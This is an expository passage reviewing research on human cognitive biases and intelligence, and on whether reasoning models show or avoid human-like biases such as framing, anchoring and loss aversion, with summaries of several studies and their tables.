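Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one score that is associated with variation in the other. That share is 25 percent for a correlation of .50 and 9 percent for a correlation of .30.

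The table shows moderate correlations for framing and anchoring, although the 2008 studies found none. Test design probably explains much of the difference. Stanovich and West say that these biases are largely independent of intelligence in between-subjects designs, where each person sees one version of a problem and the researchers compare groups. To give each person a framing score, a test has to show them both wordings, and an attentive person may then notice the connection. Intelligent people seem to do better when the task includes a hint that something needs correcting. This supports premise 4 for some biases but counts against premise 3, which requires the reasoner to find the problem unprompted.

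Some findings of no correlation are less secure than others. It takes a large sample to show that one group is less biased than another, so studies could miss a modest benefit of intelligence. Results on anchoring also conflict. Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz found in 2009 that higher ability did not lessen the effect, while Bergman and colleagues found in 2010 that it reduced the effect without eliminating it.

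Most of these participants were university students, whose abilities vary less than the whole population's, and this shrinks correlations. If the students' scores had 60 percent of the population's spread, a correlation of .30 among them would correspond to about .46 in the population, provided the same straight-line relationship held across the full range of ability. A true correlation of zero would still be zero among students.

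Kaufman raised a broader objection with Stanovich. He finds that the general factor shared by many intelligence tests correlates very strongly with the one shared by tests of rationality. Stanovich replied that rationality is not a single underlying trait. He compared it to life stress, which researchers measure by combining events such as divorce and job loss, although a divorce gives no reason to expect a job loss. He did accept correlations of .50 to .60 between cognitive ability and probabilistic reasoning, after correction for the unreliability of individual tests. Even if Kaufman is right, more intelligent people could still be just as prone to particular biases.

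The low correlations for anomalies of preference and for discounting are harder to interpret, because some of these choices may not be errors. If steep discounting is partly a matter of taste, there is little reason to expect intelligent people to discount at the same rate. But a low correlation alone doesn't show that a choice reflects a person's values, since a bias that nobody notices would also produce a low correlation.

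### Favouring one's own side

Myside bias is the tendency to produce and evaluate evidence, and to test hypotheses, in ways that favour one's existing opinions. Stanovich, West and Toplak (2013), in *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence*, reviewed several kinds of experiment and found that the size of the bias had very little relation to intelligence. In one experiment, students wrote arguments for and against a proposal, such as making students pay the full cost of their education. They wrote more for their own side, and the imbalance was no smaller among the more able students. In another analysis, the researchers divided a large student sample by ability and looked at 15 issues on which people's beliefs followed their own circumstances. Smokers, for example, were less likely to acknowledge the harm of second-hand smoke. The bias was no smaller in the higher-ability group on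 any of the 15 issues.

The same researchers told one group of American students that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash, and 78 percent of them thought the United States should ban the car. A second group read the same statistic about an American car, the Ford Explorer, and only 51 percent thought Germany should ban it. The gap was as large among students above the median in intelligence as among those below it.

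A participant could defend some of this difference as a value by saying they care more about deaths in their own country. A smoker who discounts evidence about smoke cannot use that defence, because the harm is a matter of fact. Stanovich warns against treating every political disagreement as a failure of reasoning. People who agree about the effects of a fuel tax may still disagree about how much economic growth to give up for cleaner air, and he sees no reason why more intelligence would make them agree.

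Stanovich, West and Toplak attribute the lack of correlation between intelligence and myside bias to people not being warned to set their beliefs aside. In the logic problem about cigarettes, the instructions include this warning, and more intelligent people follow it more successfully. People reading about a foreign car get no such warning. Education may help even where intelligence doesn't. The Wright Initiative reports a finding that students who had spent longer at university showed less myside bias, though these students may also differ in other ways.

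People are also poor at judging how biased they are. Psychologists measure this bias blind spot by asking people how susceptible they are to a bias and how susceptible the average person is. Most rate themselves as less susceptible. In 2012 Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich found that the gap was larger among people who scored higher on measures such as cognitive ability and the disposition to think things through. These people generally did no better on bias problems, so their extra confidence was unjustified. The size of a person's blind spot for anchoring, for instance, did not predict how strongly an anchor affected them.

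West and his colleagues noted that most biases are either weaker in people of higher ability or unrelated to ability, and that the blind spot is an exception. They did not find that intelligent people are more biased in general, although popular accounts have turned their result into that claim. The blind spot matters for premise 3 because people who believe they are less biased than others have less reason to check themselves for bias.

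### Numerate people and political data

Better reasoning could make a bias worse if people use it to defend what they already believe. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* with a table of results that people often misread. Some participants were told that the numbers came from a trial of a skin-rash treatment, and others that they came from a study of a ban on guns. Reading such a table correctly means comparing rates. If 200 of 300 treated patients and 80 of 100 untreated patients improve, more treated patients improve, but at a lower rate (67 percent against 80).

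Highly numerate people did better than others when the data were about a skin-rash treatment. When the data were about gun control, answers were less accurate and split along political lines, and the split was widest among the most numerate. Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people use their skill selectively, to reach the result that fits their political outlook.

Uneven checking produces wrong answers whatever its motive. The motive may be reasonable, since someone who already has good evidence about gun laws might have cause to look harder at a table that seems to contradict it. But the question was what the data in the table supported, and a participant's earlier evidence has no bearing on that.

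Later work has not consistently reproduced the finding. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, ran a similar experiment on immigration policy with 746 Western Europeans. They reproduced what they call the motivated numeracy effect but found no evidence that highly numerate participants were more polarised. Ballarini and Sloman, who were testing a way to reduce bias, said they had failed to replicate the original effect. Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project (2017), then published a guest post questioning whether Ballarini and Sloman's experiment was close enough to the original to count as a replication. There is therefore better evidence that numeracy often fails to protect people from political bias than that it makes them more biased. Only the second claim would be a human example of the failure that premise 5 rules out, in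 which added reasoning introduces a new distortion.

### Training against bias

If people often lack the rule or fail to notice that it applies, training should reduce bias without making anyone more intelligent. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) tested this with a single session of either a computer game or an instructional video. The games warned players about a bias, taught them which way it skews judgment, and gave them practice with personal feedback.

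| Training | Reduction in bias immediately | Reduction at least two months later |
|---|---|---|
| Game | at least 32% | at least 24% |
| Video | at least 19% | at least 19% |

Morewedge and colleagues also found that participants improved on kinds of problem the training had not covered. This makes it less likely that they had merely memorised answers, although they may still have recognised the later questions as tests of bias.

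Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Transfers to the Field*, tested whether training against bias helps when people aren't told that it applies to the task. Business students played a game about confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes, either before or after they worked on a business case in one of their courses. Those who trained first were more likely to choose the best solution, and their write-ups suggested that they tested their first idea in a less one-sided way. PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* cautions that this is a single field experiment and needs replication.

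### From people to AI systems

Stanovich's account applies to an AI system more readily than the human correlations do. To override a tempting default answer, any reasoner needs to know a rule that conflicts with it, notice the conflict, and be able to work out an alternative. A large language model's training text probably contains the rules many times. Longer thinking gives the model more room to carry out an override, but it may not monitor itself well enough to start one. A model given the disease problem in a fresh conversation also receives only one wording and no warning, like a participant in a between-subjects experiment. Intelligence helped people least under those conditions.

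These correlations transfer poorly to AI systems. They describe differences among people, mostly students, within a narrow range of ability, and a relationship that is flat within that range might not stay flat far above it. People can also hold only a few items in working memory at once, while a language model can write down its intermediate steps and return to them. Where a human bias comes from limited working memory, the model may not face the same limit. The political results also depend on motives. Kahan and colleagues think that people protect beliefs that tie them to their group. A model has no such group to lose, although it could learn the same pattern from what people write.

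Researchers also cannot substantially raise one person's intelligence and test that person again, so they compare people who differ in schooling, interests and much else besides intelligence. With a language model, they can vary the amount of reasoning and keep the rest of the system nearly the same.

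## Why AI systems have human-like biases

A language model might copy a human-like bias from human writing, learn it from people who rate its answers, or have some quirk that looks like a human bias on certain tests. Premise 2, that biased answers come from too little reasoning or poor reasoning, doesn't cover these causes. More reasoning should help a model that stopped too early, but it is less clear that it would undo a bias the model had learned.

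### Copying human text

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training, a language model learns to predict text, most of which was written by people. A model that predicts this text well will reproduce its patterns, including people's mistakes. Suppose people who see a $900 price tag on a sofa tend to estimate that it is worth about $900, even if it is worth $300. A model that predicts what they will write will also give a number near $900. Its error comes from predicting people accurately, not from reasoning too little about the sofa.

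In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) explain human-like biases this way. They tested 45 models on eight biases, including anchoring and framing, and found answers consistent with a bias in 17.8 to 57.3 percent of cases. These rates fit the explanation, but they also fit others, because the experiment did not vary the models' training data.

Human text is probably not the only cause, since models from different developers train on much of the same text but can respond very differently to the same change in wording. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) asked 82 models to imagine a vote in which everyone who chooses A survives, but those who choose B die if fewer than half of people choose B. One wording stressed the danger of choosing B, and the other stressed that everyone survives if most people choose it.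 The models chose B in 4.3 percent of trials under the first wording and 68.8 percent under the second. The three Mistral models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, while the three DeepSeek models went only from 25 to 35 percent. Wang and Zhang did not run the vote with people, so the shift may not be human-like, and they could not tell from the comparison why the model families differed.

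Thinking could correct a copied bias if the model had also learned the correction, and training text does include textbooks that explain the framing effect. But models also learn to produce thinking tokens by training on human text, so the same associations can influence those tokens. Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, told three reasoning models to sort words by a fixed rule, such as always putting words for men under "family" and words for women under "career". OpenAI's o3-mini used more thinking tokens when the rule went against a common association in 9 of 10 tests, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 8 of 10. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the opposite pattern in most tests about race and gender. These are social associations rather than cognitive biases, and the models may have used the extra tokens to override them. Still, the associations affected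 the reasoning even though the instructions determined the answer.

### Learning from instructions and ratings

After pretraining, developers fine-tune a model by training it further on a smaller and more specific set of data. In instruction tuning, the data are example requests with good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and training then makes the kinds of answer they prefer more likely. Raters can reward a bias without meaning to. For example, a rater who is drawn to a sure prize may find advice to take it sensible and rate that advice more highly. Raters may also favour answers that agree with their own opinions. Some researchers conjecture that human feedback makes models' preferences more human-like for this reason.

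*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared older models before and after such tuning. To test the certainty effect, the researchers had models choose between a 20 percent chance of $4,000 and a 25 percent chance of $3,000. A second version made both chances four times as high, so the $3,000 was certain. The bias score is the share of choices for the $3,000 in the second version minus its share in the first. The researchers also tested belief bias, which is judging an argument's logic by whether its conclusion is believable, as in the earlier problem about cigarettes. The third bias they tested was the decoy effect, in which a product becomes more popular when a plainly worse version of it is added to the choices. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a positive score means a bias in the same direction as people's.

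| Bias | DaVinci | DaVinci-002 | DaVinci-003 | T5 | Flan-T5 | Mistral | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.21 | −0.03 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Decoy effect, cheaper product | −0.17 | −0.08 | 0.08 | −0.15 | 0.20 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
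| Decoy effect, dearer product | −0.15 | −0.13 | −0.02 | 0.02 | −0.18 | 0.03 | 0.24 |

DaVinci (a version of OpenAI's GPT-3), T5 and Mistral had only been pretrained. The tuned models in all three families scored higher than these pretrained models on the certainty effect and belief bias, although two of these increases could be due to chance. The results for the decoy effect were mixed.

Only the comparison between DaVinci-002 and DaVinci-003 provides evidence about the effect of human feedback, because Itzhak and colleagues treat both models as instruction-tuned but only DaVinci-003 as also trained on human feedback. DaVinci-003 scored higher on all five measures of bias, most clearly on the certainty effect. But this is one pair of models, their training may have differed in other ways, and the researchers did not check whether raters had preferred biased answers.

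If a model has learned that people approve of choosing the sure prize, longer thinking might only help it argue better for that choice. Training that rewards correct answers could counteract this, but only on questions that have a correct answer. GPT-4, a stronger model whose training included mathematics problems, scored lower than DaVinci-003 on the certainty effect (0.20 against 0.43) and slightly lower on both belief measures when each model first saw one example question. Its decoy score for the more expensive product was much higher, at 0.38 against 0.00. The two models differed in too many ways to attribute these results to the mathematics training, but the generally more capable model was not less biased on every measure.

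### A habit of picking the last option

A model can score near zero on these tests by ignoring what the options say, so the untuned models' near-zero scores don't show that pretraining left them unbiased. Itzhak and colleagues found that DaVinci picked the last option almost every time in the decoy test. They had presented the options in every possible order, so any given product came last in half of the two-product questions and a third of the three-product ones. A model that always picks the last option therefore scores 1/3 − 1/2, or about −0.17, without reacting to the decoy. DaVinci scored −0.17 and −0.15. The certainty test had two options in both versions, so the same habit would give a score of zero, and DaVinci did score zero.

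This habit of choosing the last option is not human-like, but a careless test could make it look that way. Suppose an experimenter gave a model like DaVinci the disease problem and put the certain programme last in the gain wording but first in the loss wording. The model would always choose the certain programme in the gain wording and the gamble in the loss wording, which would look like a perfect framing effect.

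Flan-T5, by contrast, chose the more expensive of two products nearly every time. When the researchers added an even more expensive decoy that was plainly worse than the product Flan-T5 had chosen before, the model sometimes chose the decoy instead, which people rarely do.

Premise 2 is more plausible for quirks like these than for a preference the model has learned from people. A model that writes down each product's price and quality before answering can base its choice on them instead of on the order of the products, and it could detect that the decoy is worse.

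### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning might create biases or bring out ones that pretraining had already put there. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested this with two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. They trained each model on both its own instruction data and the other's (Tulu-2 for OLMo and Flan for T5). They repeated each combination three times, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes chance details such as the order of the training examples. They then measured 32 biases in each of the 12 resulting models. If biases come mainly from the instruction data, models trained on the same data should have similar scores, whereas if biases come mainly from pretraining, scores should be similar among models that started from the same pretrained model.

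The pretrained model mattered more than the instruction data. Itzhak and colleagues used a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when each model resembles its own group more than the other group. Grouping the models by pretrained model gave 0.104, by instruction data 0.028, and at random 0.014. Some biases also kept their direction when the instruction data was swapped. With their original instruction data, OLMo had a negative certainty effect (−0.13) and T5 a positive one (0.17). After the swap, most OLMo-based models still had a negative score and most T5-based models still had a positive one.

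A silhouette score of 0.104 is low, so the two groups overlapped considerably. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and internal design, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of those differences from the effects of pretraining. The fine-tuning method may also have made pretraining seem more influential, because it trained a small set of added parameters and left the original ones unchanged. The researchers addressed some of these doubts by finding the same pattern in versions of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which are closer in size and design and which other people had fully fine-tuned.

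Chance also played a part. For some biases, training the same model on the same data produced a score near zero with one random seed and a much higher score with another. A bias found in a single model may therefore be partly due to chance in its training.

The two experiments by Itzhak and colleagues are compatible, since tuning may bring out biases whose pattern depends on the pretrained model. But swapping data can only explain why models differ. If both pretraining collections contained the same human mistakes, every model could have copied them, and the experiment would show no difference between the groups on that bias. Developers usually add reasoning training after pretraining, as they do instruction tuning, so a bias that survives a change of instruction data might also survive reasoning training, though the experiment did not test this.

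### When thinking has a cost

Limited computation fits premise 2 best, because a reasoner that stops early really has reasoned too little to reach the best answer. Yet stopping early can still be the right policy. In resource-rational analysis, which Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, propose as a way of modelling the mind, the best way to think is the one that maximises

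expected utility of the result − expected cost of the time and mental resources used.

A heuristic, a quick rule that ignores some of the information, can score better by this measure even if it is less accurate. In the earlier card-guessing example, people who imagine drawing one card before each guess, and guess its colour, will show probability matching. Lieder and Griffiths cite an analysis in which imagining a single outcome is the best policy if making the guess takes at most three times as long as imagining the outcome. Imagining more outcomes becomes worthwhile when the stakes are higher, and people do come closer to always guessing the likelier colour when more money is at stake.

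Anchoring may have a similar explanation. In the original experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on. People then gave higher estimates of the percentage after a high number. *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder and colleagues, 2017) models this as a series of small random adjustments that start from the anchor. In the model, the mind keeps an adjustment that makes the estimate more plausible and usually rejects one that makes it much less plausible. Each step cuts an upper limit on the expected error by a constant proportion. Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012) had already argued that it may be best to stop adjusting while the estimate is still biased towards its starting value.

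Suppose an estimate starts 40 units from the truth and each step removes 20 percent of the remaining gap, so that the gap after *n* steps is 40 × 0.8ⁿ. The aim is to minimize a total penalty of 1 point for each unit of error left at the end and 2 points for each step taken. Another step is worth taking only if it removes more than 2 units, which requires a gap above 10. The gap is about 10.5 after six steps, so the seventh is worth taking. An eighth is not, because the gap is then about 8.4 and the step would remove only 1.7 units, so the best choice is to stop with an error of about 8.4.

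| Cost of each step | Steps worth taking | Gap that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 40 |
| 2 | 7 | 8.4 |
| 0.5 | 13 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.5 |

A smaller penalty for each step of thinking reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. With a penalty of 2 per step, two people with the same knowledge who started 40 units above and 40 units below the truth would still finish about 17 units apart. They would not have to calculate when to stop, or even know the size of the gap. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that evolution and learning have found good stopping rules for most decisions.

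The human evidence only partly supports this account. Time pressure, distraction and alcohol all make people adjust less, and Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) report experimental support for the idea that people vary how many adjustments they make to balance speed and accuracy. In a related model in *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* (2025), stopping too early produces anchoring in one task and a tendency to repeat the previous answer in another. But *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* (2022) reports that grogginess from waking at night did not increase anchoring.

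Paying people for accuracy also has uneven effects. It helps when they supply their own anchor, as when Americans start from 212°F to estimate the boiling point of water on Mount Everest, but it usually fails when the experimenter supplies the anchor. One set of experiments that Lieder and colleagues describe suggests that payment helps with both kinds of anchor, but only if people know whether to adjust up or down.

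The analogy fits poorly for a language model that answers directly, because the model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, regardless of whether another step would be worthwhile. It fits reasoning models better, because they can vary how long they reason and their developers can penalise length in training. Even so, QwQ-32B-preview, a reasoning model that Knipper and colleagues tested, gave anchored answers about 30 percent of the time.

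A model may also give anchored answers even if it never started from the anchor and adjusted. Much of its training text was written by people for whom thinking took time and effort, and the model could have learned their anchored answers without facing the same limits. In that case, reducing the time and effort its own thinking takes would not remove the cause. The calculation also assumes that every step closes part of the gap, which a model's thinking tokens may not do.

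## Tests of reasoning models on human bias tasks

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), whose results Chandramouli and Gernand summarise, tested a series of language models on puzzles like the bat and ball and on semantic illusions, which are questions with a false detail that readers tend to miss. Intuitive errors appeared as the models grew larger and then mostly disappeared in ChatGPT. Reasoning training cannot explain that improvement, because OpenAI had not yet released a reasoning model. Unlike the disease problem, the puzzles also have correct answers, some of them widely published. Researchers have since compared models with and without thinking on a wider range of tasks, and their results conflict.

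### Choosing between gambles

The clearest improvement is in choices between gambles. Ge and colleagues started from three pairs of gambles that resembled classic ones without copying them. They varied the order of the two gambles, whether the payoffs were gains or losses, whether the model read the probabilities or a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs, and whether it had to explain its choice. They gave each model every version ten times and recorded how often it chose a given gamble. They correlated these rates with the choices of a hypothetical agent that always chooses the gamble with the higher expected value.

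The choices of three leading reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with those of an agent that maximizes expected value. The leading conversational models, which are tuned for chat rather than long reasoning, all had correlations below 0.5. The correlation for the 360 people was only 0.14, probably because the experiment used gambles on which people tend to depart from expected value. Swapping the order of the gambles hardly affected the reasoning models' choices but often changed the conversational models' choices.

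Much of the difference between the reasoning and conversational models was not a difference in human-like bias. People were less sensitive than the conversational models to the order of the options and to the switch between gains and losses, and no leading model's choices had a correlation above 0.42 with people's. Ge and colleagues also fitted a simple formula for risky choice to each set of answers, separately estimating attitude to risk, distortion of probabilities, and decisiveness (how reliably the chooser takes the option it values more). When the probabilities were stated, the reasoning models, most conversational models and people had similar attitudes to risk and similar distortions. The reasoning models differed mainly in being more decisive. The formula ignores the order of the options, so it treats order effects as randomness too. The fit suggests that reasoning training mostly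 made choices less erratic, but it is fragile, because a second version of the formula made people look extremely averse to risk.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested four rules that together imply expected utility theory. Completeness requires a definite comparison between any two options, so they asked each question twice, swapping the options the second time, and counted a changed answer as a violation. For transitivity, they asked about every pair in a set of three options and looked for circles like the one with tea, coffee and juice. For continuity, they offered a choice between a certain $20 and a gamble that paid $30 or $10, and raised the chance of $30 from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 5. A consistent chooser should switch to the gamble once and not switch back. For independence, they checked whether a preference stayed the same when they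 mixed both options with the same third one.

Models with thinking switched on followed these rules more often than models without it, across several families and sizes, and priming them with emotions lowered their scores only slightly. The transitivity result is the most relevant to bias, because Nielsen and Rehbeck found that people mostly correct their own violations of transitivity once they see them. The independence test was much easier than the Allais choices, so a model could pass it and still choose A and D in Allais's gambles. In one example, the model chose between a 67 percent chance of $30 and a 67 percent chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in either case. The first option is better for anyone who prefers more money, and the prompt also told the model to maximise its monetary gain.

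Thinking did not remove ambiguity aversion, the preference for known probabilities over unknown ones. Tak and colleagues offered models a prize for drawing a red ball from one of two urns, one with 25 red and 25 black balls and the other with 50 balls in unknown proportions. Most models chose the urn with known proportions nearly every time, far more often than people typically do, and the small reasoning model Qwen3-4B still strongly favoured it with thinking switched on. A version of Olmo 3 without thinking seemed to have no preference only because it chose according to the order of the options.

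A single question of this kind can't show that choosing the known urn is an error, because that is the right choice if the model estimates that the unknown urn has fewer than 25 red balls. The model's choices are inconsistent only if it also chooses the known urn when black wins, since the unknown urn can't be short of both colours.

### Thirty scenarios and a signed score

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, found no improvement from thinking. The study used 30 short management scenarios from an existing benchmark, five for each of six biases. Each scenario had a control version and a version with the biasing feature added. The biases were anchoring, framing, confirmation bias, loss aversion (giving a loss more weight than an equal gain), escalation of commitment (putting more into a failing plan because of what it has already cost) and availability (judging an event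 likely because examples come easily to mind).

Seven models from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen families answered each version ten times, on scales of 7 or 11 points. Each family included a reasoning model and a comparison without thinking. For OpenAI, both were GPT-5.1, with thinking switched on or off. Kraishan also tested several limits on thinking, up to 8,192 tokens, bringing the total to 12,350 calls.

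The signed score measures how far the added feature moved the average answer:

*s* = *k* × (mean answer with the feature − mean answer without it) ÷ (number of points on the scale − 1)

The division expresses the shift as a fraction of the scale's range. *k* is 1 if the human bias would raise the answer and −1 if it would lower it, so a positive score always means a shift in the human direction. Suppose a high anchor moves the average answer from 5.0 to 6.6 on an 11-point scale. The score is 1.6 ÷ 10, or 0.16. A low anchor that moved the average from 5.0 to 3.4 would give the same score, and a shift away from either anchor would give a negative one. Kraishan also analysed the scores' absolute values, because a shift in either direction suggests that something irrelevant affected the answer.

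| Bias | Mean signed score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 0.163 | 0.111 to 0.215 |
| Availability | −0.035 | −0.068 to 0.005 |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 |
| Confirmation bias | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 |
| Framing | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | −0.914 to 0.031 |

Kraishan tested seven models and found that only anchoring ran in the same direction as in humans. Framing reliably ran in the opposite direction. Loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation of commitment also ran in the opposite direction in all seven models, but Kraishan tested each with only five scenarios and could not establish that these three reversals would hold in other scenarios.

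The reasoning models were no less biased than their counterparts. The average size of their scores was 0.031 higher, with a 95 percent interval from −0.010 to 0.074. The interval includes zero, so this is not good evidence that reasoning makes bias worse. The largest average reduction within the interval is 0.010, which is very small compared with the average score size of about 0.25 for the models without thinking on these scenarios. No model's scores reliably shrank in size as it produced more thinking tokens, and anchoring was as strong with the most thinking as with none.

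Kraishan's study and the one by Ge and colleagues both tested GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1. In Ge and colleagues' study, the two models behaved almost exactly like expected-value maximisers. The choice of models therefore can't fully explain the conflict between the studies, and the tasks must account for much of it.

### Mixed results on other tests

For each bias, Knipper and colleagues gave each of 45 models a resistance score, the share of answers that did not show the bias. They concluded that reasoning models resisted framing better than other models of the same size but made no comparable gains on other biases. Their scores are less consistent than this conclusion suggests. In the table, Qwen2.5-32B is an ordinary model, and the other three are reasoning models of the same size and family. The last was trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1.

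| Bias | Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B-preview | QwQ-32B | DeepSeek-R1 (Qwen, 32B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Availability | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Confirmation | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Framing | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Reading good or bad meaning into ambiguous events | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Explaining behaviour by character and not circumstances | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
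| Avoiding a possible loss despite a better average payoff | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Judging likelihood by stereotype | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.52 |

QwQ-32B resisted all eight biases better than Qwen2.5-32B, and its gain on stereotypes was nearly as large as its gain on framing. The preview version of QwQ-32B improved on those two biases but did worse on the other six. Among 70B models, a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's output had almost the same average score as the ordinary Llama 3.3 (0.738 against 0.740). It gained only 0.02 on framing and lost about 0.1 on two other biases. Testing only one of these reasoning models could therefore suggest that reasoning training helps generally, helps with a couple of biases, or makes no difference overall.

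Results on medical cases were also mixed. *LLM Reasoning Does Not Protect Against Clinical Cognitive Biases* tested Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-32B and a reasoning version of each on BiasMedQA, a set of 1,273 clinical cases for testing seven biases. The reasoning versions were more accurate overall, with odds ratios of 4.0 for Llama and 3.6 for Qwen. For example, if an ordinary model got 60 percent of the cases right (odds of 1.5 to 1), an odds ratio of 4 would mean that the reasoning version got about 86 percent right (odds of 6 to 1).

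Yet reasoning did not consistently prevent the biases, and it made Llama more vulnerable to some of them, with odds ratios of 0.6 for frequency bias and 0.5 for recency bias. If these ratios multiply the reasoning version's overall advantage of 4.0, as they would in a standard analysis of this kind, it would still have twice the ordinary version's odds of being right on cases with recency bias (4.0 × 0.5). For example, a recency cue might lower the ordinary model's accuracy from 60 to 50 percent and the reasoning model's from 86 to 67 percent. A hospital would probably still prefer the reasoning model because it gives more correct answers, even though its greater vulnerability to recency bias contradicts the claim that reasoning protects against bias.

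### Whether the answer can be calculated

The results may conflict because reasoning helps when a calculation can identify the better option. This fits the results on gambles, where one option usually had a higher expected value. In another experiment, Tak and colleagues offered models choices such as $20 for certain or a 40 percent chance of $55, which is worth $22 on average. Models without thinking often gambled about as much when the gamble was worth less than the certain amount as when it was worth more. Qwen3-4B with thinking switched sharply between the two options at the point where their expected values were equal.

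Knipper and colleagues' framing test also included questions whose answers a model could work out. In one example, the user must choose between a surgeon with an 11 percent mortality rate and one with an 83 percent success rate. Subtracting 11 from 100 shows that the first surgeon has the higher success rate, at 89 percent. The disease problem has no better option to work out, because its two programmes have the same expected outcome.

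Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, tested five models on choices between options with the same average value. In each scenario, a model could take half a point for certain, a 50 percent chance of one point or a 25 percent chance of two points. Payne scored these options 0, 1 and 2 for risk, and measured the framing effect as the average risk score in the loss version minus the average in the gain version. The models included Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 with and without thinking, which allows a direct comparison.

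| Scenario | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| Border dispute | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Maritime crisis | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Border dispute, in French | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Trade route | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Business merger | 0.08 | −0.24 |
| Career change | −0.56 | −0.60 |

The average size of these effects is 0.57 in both columns. The reasoning model o3 also took more risk in the loss version of all four geopolitical scenarios, although the effect was small in some of them. In the military scenarios, it calculated the expected values correctly about 85 percent of the time, but the options had equal expected values, so the calculation gave it no reason to prefer one. After noting this tie, o3 chose the moderate risk in one answer because it would deter the other state, and chose to negotiate in another because that option avoided risk. Both reasons are sensible,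 and the wording of the scenario may have influenced which one o3 used.

When Payne replaced the stories with mathematical symbols, the framing effects vanished. GPT-4o and o3 always said they were indifferent between the options, for both gains and losses, and they showed no framing effect when Payne made them choose. GPT-4o is not a reasoning model, so its framing effect disappeared without reasoning training. Payne concludes that the bias is tied to the language of the stories. But o3's answers referred to a linear value function, which by definition makes a chooser neutral towards risk. If the problem supplied that function, the models were following a rule that the stories had not specified.

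Ge and colleagues also gave models lists of past payoffs, so the models had to estimate the probabilities themselves to find the better gamble. All the leading models moved away from expected value in this condition, the reasoning models moderately and the conversational ones dramatically. Most of the smaller open reasoning models also moved a long way. Reasoning training therefore did less to keep choices close to expected value when the calculation was harder to set up.

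If this explanation is right, a reasoning model could ignore framing when one gamble has a higher expected value but still be affected by it when the expected values are equal, as they are in the disease problem. Chandramouli and Gernand left reasoning models out of their framing study because Ge and colleagues had found such models largely insensitive to framing. But Ge and colleagues used gambles with unequal expected values, so their result may not hold when the values are equal.

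### Whether the tests use the right norm

Some of these scores also depend on treating risk neutrality as correct. Ge and colleagues' framing measure appears to do this. Judging by its formula, a chooser is consistent if its preference reverses when gains become losses of the same size, as an expected-value maximiser's would. Suppose someone prefers a sure $50 to an even chance of $110, and a sure loss of $50 to an even chance of losing $110. The formula gives this person the lowest possible score, although avoiding both gambles is a stable and ordinary kind of caution.

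A different problem with Payne's championship scenario is that the game is tied with two minutes left in the gain version, but the team is 15 points behind in the loss version. If the aim is to win, a certain half-point lead in a tied game is better than a 25 percent chance of two points. A team 15 points behind has no reason to play safe, because keeping the deficit steady still means losing. Taking more risk is then good strategy, and many coaches do it. The study's largest effect may therefore be a reasonable response to two different situations rather than a framing effect, which requires the same outcomes under two descriptions. This does not explain the smaller effects in the border and maritime scenarios as easily.

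The norm matters most for Kraishan's results on loss aversion. Kraishan notes that an expected-value maximiser would produce the strongly negative scores found on these scenarios. An analysis that considered only the size of the scores would therefore count a model that followed expected value, with no loss aversion, as heavily biased. Loss aversion has the largest scores of the six biases and accounts for about a third of their average size.

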